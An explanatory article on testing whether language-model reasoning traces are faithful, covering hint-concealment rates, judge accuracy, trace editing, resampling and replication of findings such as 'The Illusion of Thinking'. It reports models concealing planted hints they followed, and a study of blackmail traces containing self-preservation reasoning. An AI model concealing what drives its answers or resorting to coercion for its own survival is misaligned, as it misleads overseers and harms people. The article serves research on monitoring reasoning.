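Young used the same six kinds of hints on 12 downloadable models and 498 questions. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

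### Calculating the rates

A cue test needs a baseline, because a model may choose the hinted option without being influenced by the hint. Suppose a model picks option B 20% of the time whether or not the prompt contains a hint toward B. If a tester runs the question once without the hint and once with it, the answer will change to B by chance in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of pairs. Without a baseline, the tester would count the traces in these pairs as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though it had no influence.

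*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) uses separate measures for following a hint and for concealing it. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions and hints at a wrong option each time. The model picks that option 5 times without the hint and 35 times with it, and 20 of those 35 traces acknowledge the hint.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
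| Follow rate | 35 / 100 | 35% |
| Concealment among followers | 15 / 35 | 43% |
| Concealed following above the baseline | 15% − 5% | 10 points |

The last measure adjusts for the 5 questions on which the model would probably have picked the hinted option anyway. If none of those 5 traces mentioned the hint, the hint changed 30 answers, and the traces for 10 of them (33%) did not acknowledge it.

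Dhoot and colleagues tested 11 models on difficult science questions, with a wrong answer planted in the data surrounding each question. The rate at which models followed the planted answer without disclosing it ranged from 3 points above the baseline for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 points above it for GPT-5.5. How often a model followed the planted answers did not predict how often it concealed doing so. Gemini 3 Flash followed them most often but disclosed this at an average rate, while GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often and disclosed this least. Combining the two rates into one score would hide this difference.

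They also used only questions that each model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. A model that doesn't know the answer may reasonably rely on a hint, and we would learn little from that about how it treats hints when it can solve the problem.

When models had to calculate which option a hint meant, most of the 11 models rarely followed the hint without showing the calculation in the trace. Models may have followed fewer of these hints because they couldn't decode them, or because they were less likely to use a hint that needed decoding, even when they could decode it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

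### What counts as a mention

Most cue tests use a second language model to judge the traces, and the result depends on the judge's instructions. Dhoot and colleagues asked whether the trace either refers to the planted answer or relies on it. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) uses a stricter prompt, which requires a clear statement that the hint caused the choice. A trace that noted "the metadata says E" and then argued for E on other grounds could pass the first test and fail the second.

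Borderline cases can be common. Dhoot and colleagues also tested successive training stages of the model OLMo-3. At the last stage, 76% of the traces judged to conceal the hint still mentioned the planted metadata, often by citing a success rate that came with the answer. Counting any such mention as disclosure would give a much lower concealment rate.

Young cites an earlier comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. For hints based on somebody's opinion, two of the methods had a kappa of 0.06, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Rates from studies with different judges are therefore hard to compare.

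A judge can also seem more accurate than it is. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) report in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that their judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. But only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found just 31% of the real ones. Agreement can be high despite such errors if mentions are rare. For example, if 15 of 100 traces mention the hint, a judge that finds 5 of them and wrongly flags 8 others agrees with people on 82 traces. A judge that always answered "no" would agree on 85. A tester should therefore check a sample by hand and report both how many of the judge's reported mentions are false and how many real mentions it misses.

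Asking a model what influenced it cannot replace such a test, because its answer can be wrong. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) removed single words from the text before a prediction and recorded when the most probable next token changed. They then asked the same model whether removing the word would make a difference. It wrongly said no in 11–80% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. Some of these changes were trivial, though. In one example, removing "and" changed the most probable next word from "complete" to "significant", which had already been nearly as probable.

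### Whether an unmentioned hint makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue, using three kinds of evidence, that cue tests wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that affected a model's calculations, so a trace may describe part of the process accurately but leave out the hint.

In one experiment, traces that had failed a cue test were replaced with three dots, and the model was asked for the answer again. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did. Those traces had evidently affected the answer, although they did not mention the hint.

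They also generated 128 traces per question and calculated faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k traces that lead to the hinted answer mentions the hint. This is like pass@k, but it counts mentions of the hint instead of correct answers. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the small model gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 with 16 traces, while two other models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern, extra traces hardly raised the score for any of the three models.

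Finding at least one mention of the hint in 16 traces is weak evidence that the traces that omit it are merely incomplete. If a model mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. Someone who reads a single trace would still find no mention 87% of the time.

Their third method, causal mediation analysis, provides better evidence. Let x be the prompt without the hint and x_h the prompt with it, c the trace written without the hint and c_h the trace written with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

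$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% when the prompt contains no hint and the trace was written without one. If adding the hint but keeping that trace raises the probability to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If leaving the hint out but using a trace written under its influence raises it to 45%, the indirect effect is 35 points, and the trace carries much of the influence. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions. However, some of the traces judged not to mention the hint may have mentioned it, since their judge missed about two thirds of mentions.

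Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, avoided this problem by picking silent traces by hand, one from each of 40 questions on which a hint had made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B more likely to give a certain wrong answer. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the trace, and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the old trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. Across all their traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint.

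These results show that a trace can help produce an answer even if it doesn't disclose the hint. Such a trace still fails the cue test. If it leaves out a professor's opinion, a reader can't tell from it whether that opinion swayed the model, whatever the reason for the omission. The objection mainly limits what can be concluded from the test, because a low acknowledgement rate for planted hints is not evidence that the model ignores its written steps.

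### Cutting and altering the trace

To find out whether the answer depends on the trace, a tester has to change the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four such tests. They used a model with 175 billion parameters, eight sets of multiple-choice questions and 100 traces per question:

- Early answering: cut the trace off after each sentence and ask for the answer.
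- Adding mistakes: replace one sentence with a false version and let the model continue from there.
- Filler: replace the trace with dots, to see whether the extra length alone improves accuracy.
- Paraphrasing: reword the beginning and let the model continue, to see whether the exact wording matters.

In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It had used the altered figure even though the correct one was still in the question.

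Lanham and colleagues summarize early answering with the area over the curve. For each cut, they plot how often the model gives the same answer as with the full trace, and measure the area above that line. If a four-sentence trace gives matches of 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% after zero to four sentences, the area is 0.35. A value near 0 means that the model would have given the same answer at any point. These are four of their results:

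| Questions | Area, early answering | Area, adding mistakes | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model depended on its trace for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer without one. On LogiQA the trace often changed the answer but improved accuracy by only one point, so a model can depend on its trace without gaining much accuracy from it. Filler text did not improve accuracy on any task, and paraphrasing the trace made little difference, so neither the extra computation nor the exact wording seems to explain the benefit of a trace.

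A low value doesn't prove that a trace is unfaithful. A person who knows immediately that 10 × 12 is 120 can still explain truthfully how to work it out. But if the model had the answer before writing the steps, the steps did not produce it, and the tester has less reason to trust them as an explanation.

### Planted errors in newer models

Lanham and colleagues' traces averaged four sentences. Reasoning models write much longer traces and often check their own work. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine downloadable reasoning models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine had solved. The researchers interrupted each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They then made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a Wikipedia paragraph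 or random characters, or paraphrasing everything so far. The model finished each altered trace eight times.

The researchers called a model robust on a problem if at least five of the eight answers were correct. By this measure, most models recovered almost every time from most changes. Early changes did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. Recovery could lengthen the traces, and Wikipedia text made them more than three times as long on average.

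Paraphrasing was the most consistently harmful change, although it left the meaning intact. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt, such as "let me check". Only 6.8% did in the paraphrased beginnings, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their sentences. The harm from paraphrasing differs from what Lanham and colleagues found, probably because newer models rely on expressions of doubt to start checking their work. The wording of a trace can therefore affect the answer even if it contains no hidden information.

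Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a correct solution to a school mathematics problem, and then the same beginning with one of five changes. Each change covered 100 problems. These are some of the results for a wrong calculation:

| Model | Accuracy with correct beginning | Accuracy with wrong calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
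| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The average drop was 18 points for a wrong calculation, 8.6 for a change of units, and less than 3 for a false opinion, missing steps or superfluous text. The figure for units may be too high, because the grading program accepted only the original unit, even though an answer in seconds can be correct if a question asks only "How long will it take?" The models did not write the solutions themselves, so this experiment shows how far they rely on supplied working rather than how they use their own traces.

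### Correcting an error or ignoring it

A model that gives the right answer after an error is planted in its written reasoning may have corrected the error, or it may have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the written reasoning clearly contributes to the answer only in the first.

Suppose a model is working out 17 × 24 and has written 17 × 20 = 340. The tester adds the false line 17 × 4 = 78 and lets the model continue:

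| Continuation | Final answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 340 + 78 = 418 | 418 | The model used the planted number |
| "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68", then 340 + 68 = 408 | 408 | The model responded to the error and corrected it |
| 340 + 68 = 408, without comment | 408 | The model may have corrected the error silently or recalculated |
| "The answer is 408" | 408 | The model may not have needed the trace |

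Aravindan and Kejriwal saw several of these patterns. Given the false sum 42 + 14 = 54, GPT-4o mini used 54 in its next steps and got the wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash labeled another planted number a typo and replaced it. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the partial solution for mistakes, then calculated the right value without pointing out the mistake.

The reasoning models tested by von Recum and colleagues expressed doubt much more often in the first few sentences after the inserted text, and returned to their usual level after about five. In the logic problems, the researchers added "Wait" after each change to test whether doubt helps. This raised the robust share by 20.5 points when the change was the start of an unrelated trace, inserted early. After a wrong step, the gain was less than one point, but there was little room for improvement.

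Another experiment in the same study suggests that much of the recovery comes from solving the problem again. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was robust on 65.3% of problems when it continued its own altered traces, and on 67.1% when it continued those of the much stronger QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% when it continued the small model's traces. Robustness depended mainly on which model finished the work, but the traces stopped at 30% of their length, so most of the work remained.

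Two controls would help a tester separate the explanations. First, the tester can ask for the answer without any trace. If the model answers 408 nearly every time, its recovery from the planted error shows little about whether it read the trace. Second, the tester can alter something that appears only in the trace. For example, the tester could ask the model to choose a two-digit number and multiply it by 24. If the model writes "I choose 17" and the tester changes this to 19 before the multiplication, a model that uses its trace should answer 456, because it can't recover the 17 from the question.

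The tester also needs to run the unaltered trace repeatedly to see how often the model fails without a planted error.

### Resampling from one sentence

A planted sentence may have little effect only because it doesn't fit the rest of the trace. Resampling avoids this problem by using text that the model generates itself. The tester cuts the trace just before a chosen sentence, has the model continue from there many times, and compares the final answers with those from continuations that keep the sentence.

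Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Many replacements mean nearly the same as the original, so the researchers use only those that differ clearly in meaning. For a sentence S, let p(a) be the share of continuations that end in answer a when S stays in place, and p′(a) the share when a different sentence replaces it. They define the importance of S as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

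$$\text{importance}(S) = \sum_a p'(a)\,\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

Suppose 80% of continuations end in the answer 19 and 20% in 20 when the sentence is present, but 30% end in 19 and 70% in 20 when a different sentence replaces it. The sentence's importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58. A sentence with no effect would still score slightly above zero, because two random samples are rarely identical. With two possible answers and 100 continuations in each case, its average score would be about 0.01.

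In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and each of the other four digits takes four binary digits. The model first worked toward 20, counting four binary digits for all five. The share of continuations that reached the correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first.

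Early answering would have missed the importance of sentence 13. If the tester cuts the trace there and demands an answer, the model gets the question wrong because it hasn't yet done the conversion. Resampling lets the model carry out the plan before answering. Across 20 traces from ten mathematics problems, sentences that stated plans or expressed uncertainty had more influence than those that contained calculations. Once the model has chosen a plan, the calculations often follow from it.

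Removing a sentence once may not remove its idea, because the model can write something similar a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea stays out of the trace, then measure the effect on the outcome. They call the number of attempts this takes the sentence's resilience.

One study examined reasoning traces from a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Some traces contained statements that look like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These statements were easy to remove, usually within one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the four tested models chose blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A reason stated in a trace may therefore contribute little to the decision, at least in this scenario.

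The same study compared inserted sentences with resampled ones. Inserting handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, or sentences from other traces, usually changed the outcome very little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. Tests that insert sentences can therefore underestimate how much a model depends on its trace. If an inserted sentence has no effect, a tester should try resampling before concluding that the trace is irrelevant.

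Resampling takes a lot of compute. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations from every sentence would total about 14,400 for a trace of average length. A tester with less compute could resample from only a few sentences, such as those where the model chooses a method or rejects an earlier result.

### Comparing traces across runs

These methods test one trace at a time. To find out whether the reasoning recurs, the tester also has to compare traces from different runs, and the result depends on what counts as a match.

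| What has to match | How to compare it | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Count identical passages or calculate how similar the sentences are | The same argument in different words |
| Steps | Label the role of each step and compare the sequences | Different methods with the same sequence of roles |
| Method | Sort the traces into categories defined in advance | Whether the written method led to the answer |
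| Influential sentences | Resample each trace and compare the sentences with the largest effects | Small influences spread over many sentences |

*PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) uses a language model to label each reasoning step as setup, computation, checking or final answer, then counts how often one role follows another. In traces from four small reasoning models, the step after a computation was another computation 71.5% of the time. Traces that ended in a wrong answer tended to get stuck in checking. They moved from computation to checking 4.1 percentage points more often than correct traces, and returned from checking to computation 5.9 points less often.

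A tester could make the same table for two sets of runs and see whether the pattern is stable. Similar tables would not show that the model used the same method, because two solutions to 17 × 24 can both consist of a setup step, three computations and a final answer even if they use different methods.

In a larger comparison of influential sentences, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates. They used eight résumés under different names and generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings and measured how each group changed the probability of an interview. Each group had similar effects in different traces, so traces with different wording can reach a decision for the same reason. For example, calling a candidate overqualified made rejection more likely.

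Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, measure the quality of traces instead of their similarity. They sample 16 traces per problem and estimate the model's confidence in each from its least probable tokens. They keep the most confident 10%, and GPT-4o mini rates a sample of them from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. The score rescales each rating to between 0 and 1 and averages them:

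$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{d=1}^{4}\frac{s_d-1}{4}$$

Ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 3 give 0.75. "Faithfulness" here means that a judge reading the trace finds it consistent and sees no hidden shortcuts. A high faithfulness rating is not evidence that the trace determined the answer.

The score can still distinguish between models that are equally accurate. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both solved 63.6% of the problems in MATH500, but their scores differed by 16.5 points on a 100-point scale. Without the confidence filter, the ratings also ranked models more consistently than accuracy did across four prompt and temperature settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.49. A consistent ranking of models by trace quality doesn't show that any model writes the same kind of trace twice, since two excellent traces can use different methods.

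### Ten runs of 17 × 24

Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 in ten runs and answers 408 each time. In six runs it splits the 24, and in four it rounds the 17 up to 20:

- 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408
- 20 × 24 = 480, 3 × 24 = 72, and 480 − 72 = 408

All the answers agree, and every step is correct. To measure agreement on the method, the tester can calculate how often two randomly chosen runs share one. Ten runs form 45 pairs, of which 15 use the first method twice and 6 use the second twice:

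$$\frac{\binom{6}{2}+\binom{4}{2}}{\binom{10}{2}} = \frac{15+6}{45} = 47\%$$

Squaring the shares and adding them, 0.6² + 0.4², would give 52%, because it allows a run to form a pair with itself.

With two methods and ten runs, an even split would give 44%, the lowest possible value, and a nine-to-one split would give 80%. The result here was 47%, so the model shows almost no preference for either method. The figure would be lower if the tester had sorted the traces more finely, for example by whether the model multiplied by 20 or by 4 first. The tester should therefore fix the categories before reading the traces and have a second person sort some of the traces independently. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of how often the model uses each method. The 95% Wilson interval for the first method's share is 31% to 83%.

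Whether this counts against reproducible reasoning depends on the claim being tested. The four other runs refute the claim that the model always splits the second factor, but all ten runs support the claim that it reliably produces a valid calculation. Both methods follow the rules of arithmetic exactly, and teachers encourage pupils to use more than one method, so switching between them does not seem to be bad reasoning.

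Variation in method matters if the methods are not equally reliable. Suppose that on harder problems the first method succeeds 99% of the time and the second 80%. A model that uses the first in 60% of runs and the second in 40% would solve 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.80 ≈ 91% of them. Most of its failures would come from the second method, so the tester should grade the answers separately for each method. The method can also matter for its own sake, for instance if an agency has to decide every application by the same procedure. The agency could prescribe the procedure in the prompt and measure the share of traces that follow it.

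The most informative report gives all three results: 100% agreement on the answer, 100% valid solutions and 47% agreement on the method. None of these shows that the written reasoning is faithful, because a model may be able to produce 408 without writing out any steps, and ten identical traces could all leave out the same hint.

### Hidden traces and unwritten steps

Most of these tests require the raw trace, which commercial providers often withhold. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI offered only summaries in May 2026, and what Anthropic showed depended on the model and the settings.

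A cue test on a summary of the reasoning can show that the model disclosed the hint, but not that it concealed it, because the summary may have left out a mention in the raw trace. Such omissions could have contributed to GPT-5.5's high concealment rate if Dhoot and colleagues had only OpenAI's summaries to judge. The final reply is an even poorer substitute for the trace. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final replies. Editing a trace or resampling from the middle of it usually requires a downloaded model.

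Even a complete trace may leave out steps, because models can do some reasoning without writing it down. Dhoot and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 multiply two numbers of three to five digits and give the remainder after dividing the product by 4. Its accuracy was at most 12 percentage points lower without a trace than with one. The remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number, so finding it is easier than finding the whole product but still takes several steps.

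The multiplication test therefore needs one more condition, in which the model must give the product immediately. If pass@1 at eight digits falls from 95% to 5%, the model usually needs to write out its working to get the product right. If pass@1 stays at 95%, a verified solution rate of 90% shows that the model can write correct working, but not that it needs the working to find the answer.

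## Repeating published findings on newer models

Suppose a tester publishes the results of the multiplication test, and a colleague wants to check them a year later. If the tester saved the outputs, the colleague can grade them again and recompute the scores. If the model is still available, the colleague can rerun the test on it. The colleague can also run the test on newer models to see whether the conclusion applies to them. People call all three checks replications, but a failure means something different in each case.

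| Check | What changes | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the result from saved outputs | Only the analysis | The paper has an error, or leaves out a choice that affects the result |
| Rerun the test on the same model | The random draws, and any condition that nobody recorded or controlled | If the gap is too large for chance, some condition has changed or the original test had a fault |
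| Test other models | The model | The conclusion does not apply to those models, but may be true of the original one |

If the published pass@1 is 95% on 1,000 eight-digit problems, a recomputed score of 94.9% means that one answer was graded differently, and it should be possible to find that answer. Chance alone would typically make a rerun on 1,000 new problems differ from the original by about 1 point, so 94% would be unremarkable, but 85% would need an explanation. A newer model scoring 99.9% wouldn't contradict the published result.

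Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the same models that had published training gains, under standard conditions. Open-RS1 showed no gain in the retest, and because the model was the same, this result counts against the original claim.

### A ranking that its author audited

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) applies all three checks to one of Sarkar's own studies, in which eight open models read prompts and listed their parts, such as rules and conditions. The same problems could affect a ranking of reasoning models, although this task doesn't test reasoning. Each model read the same prompt two to five times, and Sarkar measured agreement between its lists with the Jaccard index, the number of parts that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. For example, if two lists have four parts each and share three, the index is 3/5, or 0.6.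 The models' averages ranged from 0.39 for gpt-oss:120b to 0.96 for minimax-m2.1.

Sarkar checked the ranking by resampling the prompts 10,000 times and ranking the models again each time. gpt-oss:120b stayed last in 99% of the usable samples, but each of the top two models kept its place in only 68%. The top model's score was based on three prompts, and the second model's on 22. The ranking therefore identified the least consistent model but couldn't reliably identify the most consistent.

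Some results also depended on choices that Sarkar hadn't recorded. Several prompts had been run on the same model in more than one session, so Sarkar had to choose which session to analyze. Using the larger session gave perfect agreement in 27.6% of the combinations of prompt and model, while using the earliest gave 20.5%, and the choice changed the results for four of the eight models. Another analysis used a tolerance of 0.05, which the documentation described as relative but the program treated as absolute. Under one reading, 80 of 98 combinations settled before the last run, and under the other, 50 did. Someone recomputing these figures could easily have got different numbers from the same data without knowing why.

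Sarkar collected the data between May 30 and June 11, 2026. By August 17, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models, along with six others mentioned in the study. Sarkar could still reanalyse 293 saved outputs and found, for example, that consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. Mistral-large-3 was slightly more consistent than the much smaller ministral-3:8b, but it found 84% of the labelled parts, while the smaller model found 94%.

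An earlier version of the study described models from DeepSeek and Zhipu as inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the testing program timed out after 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure, so a model that wrote a long trace could appear to be offline. Sarkar withdrew the claim but could no longer confirm the cause, because the saved outputs were not enough to establish it and the provider had retired the models.

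Sarkar concludes that nobody can now run the study as specified, which is true of the provider's service. But the withdrawn models are open, so someone with enough hardware could run downloaded copies. If the software or number format differed from the provider's, a different result would be hard to interpret.

A provider may also update a model without withdrawing it. After users complained in 2023 that GPT-4 was getting worse, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that it had lost capabilities. But its behaviour had changed on certain prompts, so users had to alter them slightly to get the same performance. If an old prompt fails after an update, the tester should try several variants of it before concluding that the model can no longer do the task.

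### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

Saved outputs and a working model are of limited help if people disagree about what the test measured. That was the main problem with a well-known paper from June 2025 by researchers at Apple, some of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger step by step:

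- Tower of Hanoi: move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: make n red and n blue checkers swap sides in a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
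- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. They collected 25 answers for each puzzle size and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens.

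On the smallest puzzles, the models that wrote no reasoning trace did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored at or near zero on large ones, which the paper calls a collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but from eight disks upwards almost none of the solutions in its traces were correct. It also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

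Two other results seemed even more surprising. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer traces up to a point, then shorter ones as they approached the collapse. If reasoning means search, this counts against the models, because harder problems should take more searching. On the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same sizes even when the prompt included a complete solution algorithm.

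The samples were so small that even if none of 25 answers is correct, the 95% Wilson interval for the solve rate reaches 13%. The researchers also kept only answers in the requested format. DeepSeek-R1's reported accuracy of 18.2% with eight disks fits 4 correct answers out of 22, whereas 25 answers would give a multiple of 4%. Readers would need to know what was wrong with the excluded answers, since a model that stops before finishing its list might also fail to follow the format.

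### Objections to the collapse

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that appeared within days, argued that the failures came from the experiment's design. Lawsen says Claude Opus wrote most of the reply.

The clearest error was in River Crossing. With six or more pairs and a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution, so the models got a zero for not solving it. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases in a revised version, explaining that puzzles of this size need a boat for four. They point out that most of the models' failures began at three pairs, where a solution exists.

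Output limits explain less. Lawsen estimates that a move takes about 10 tokens, so the list for n disks takes about

$$10\,(2^n - 1)$$

tokens. That is 40,950 for 12 disks and 81,910 for 13. No model could have written out 13 disks within 64,000 tokens, and the revised paper leaves out everything above 12. But eight disks need only 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply had assumed that models must repeat the whole list at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Lawsen corrected this after readers objected.

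Lawsen's revised argument is that the models chose to stop. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that the failures came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. This is good evidence that the models didn't run out of tokens, but to rule out a decision to stop, a tester would have to count lists with an illegal move separately from lists that break off.

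Another possibility is that small slips add up. To test whether random sampling was to blame, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. It collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so sampling had not caused the failures. But a model can also make slips at temperature 0, and a longer list gives it more chances. Suppose a model solves five disks 95% of the time and is equally reliable at every move. For eight disks, its chance of success would be

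$$0.95^{255/31} \approx 66\%$$

Claude's near-total failure at that size is much worse than this, so a constant rate of slips does not fully explain it.

Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen admits there were too few trials for firm conclusions. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens. The experiment shows that the models knew the method, which is a standard programming exercise, but not that they could work through every move without a program.

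That fits the finding that supplying the algorithm did not help. In both experiments, the models seem to have had trouble carrying out a long procedure rather than discovering it. The remaining disagreement is largely about definitions. If a model knows the rule but breaks it at move 40, Lawsen would call that a failure of typing. Lawrence and Maasch propose that reasoning means applying rules exactly, and by that definition the model has failed at reasoning.

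The Blocks World results have a separate weakness. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one, which is much easier to find. A model that followed the instructions may have spent its tokens on a harder problem than the one the researchers graded.

### What survives, and what later models show

| Original claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Models failed at the Tower of Hanoi with 8 to 12 disks | Stands for the models tested, though some answers may have been unfinished rather than wrong |
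| Models failed at the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks | Uninformative, because the list does not fit within the limit |
| Models failed at River Crossing with 3 to 5 pairs | Stands for the models tested |
| Models failed at River Crossing with 6 or more pairs | Wrong, because no solution exists |
| Supplying the algorithm did not help | Stands for two puzzles |
| Reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning | The experiments do not establish this |

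Later achievements make the last claim harder to defend. Quanta Magazine contrasts the reported collapse with the gold medals that reasoning models later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which Gowers (2026) calls extraordinarily impressive in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*

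These successes do not replace a retest of the puzzles, because a model could improve greatly at finding proofs without improving as much at the Tower of Hanoi. Finding a proof requires ideas, and the model can try many approaches, while the Tower of Hanoi requires hundreds of exact steps in a row. Reiter (2026), in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, makes a similar point about a medical study. Participants with GPT-4o's help identified a relevant condition 42–54% of the time, compared with 55–67% for a control group who could, for example, search Google. Reiter writes that a newer model might do better, but that somebody has to show this by experiment.

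Retesting a model on the Tower of Hanoi would require only 250 answers, 25 for each size from 3 to 12 disks. Newer models were probably trained on many discussions of the original paper, so the tester could also disguise the puzzle, for example as moving crates between three docks.

### How long findings last

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, carried out such retests on a large scale. They took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated each test on a panel of 20 models, which eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with a model's release date. They then compared the value of the line on September 30, 2026, with the effect in the original paper:

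$$e = \frac{\text{fitted effect in September 2026}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}$$

A finding counts as expired if e is 0.2 or less. In 2023, for example, researchers found that ChatGPT invented 55% of the references in its literature reviews. That finding expires once the fitted rate is 11% or lower, which is one-fifth of the original rate. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a reference.

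Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired, compared with 17 of the other 41. With only nine reasoning findings, the difference is too small to show that findings about reasoning expire faster.

The expired findings include failures at counting letters and at arithmetic in other number bases. Models also stopped overthinking simple sums within about six weeks of theTendency's discovery, according to *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a Russian news report on the study. These are probably three of the five reasoning claims, although Queen and Zou's summary doesn't sort the expired findings by topic. Failures at questions that require combining two facts had weakened but not expired.

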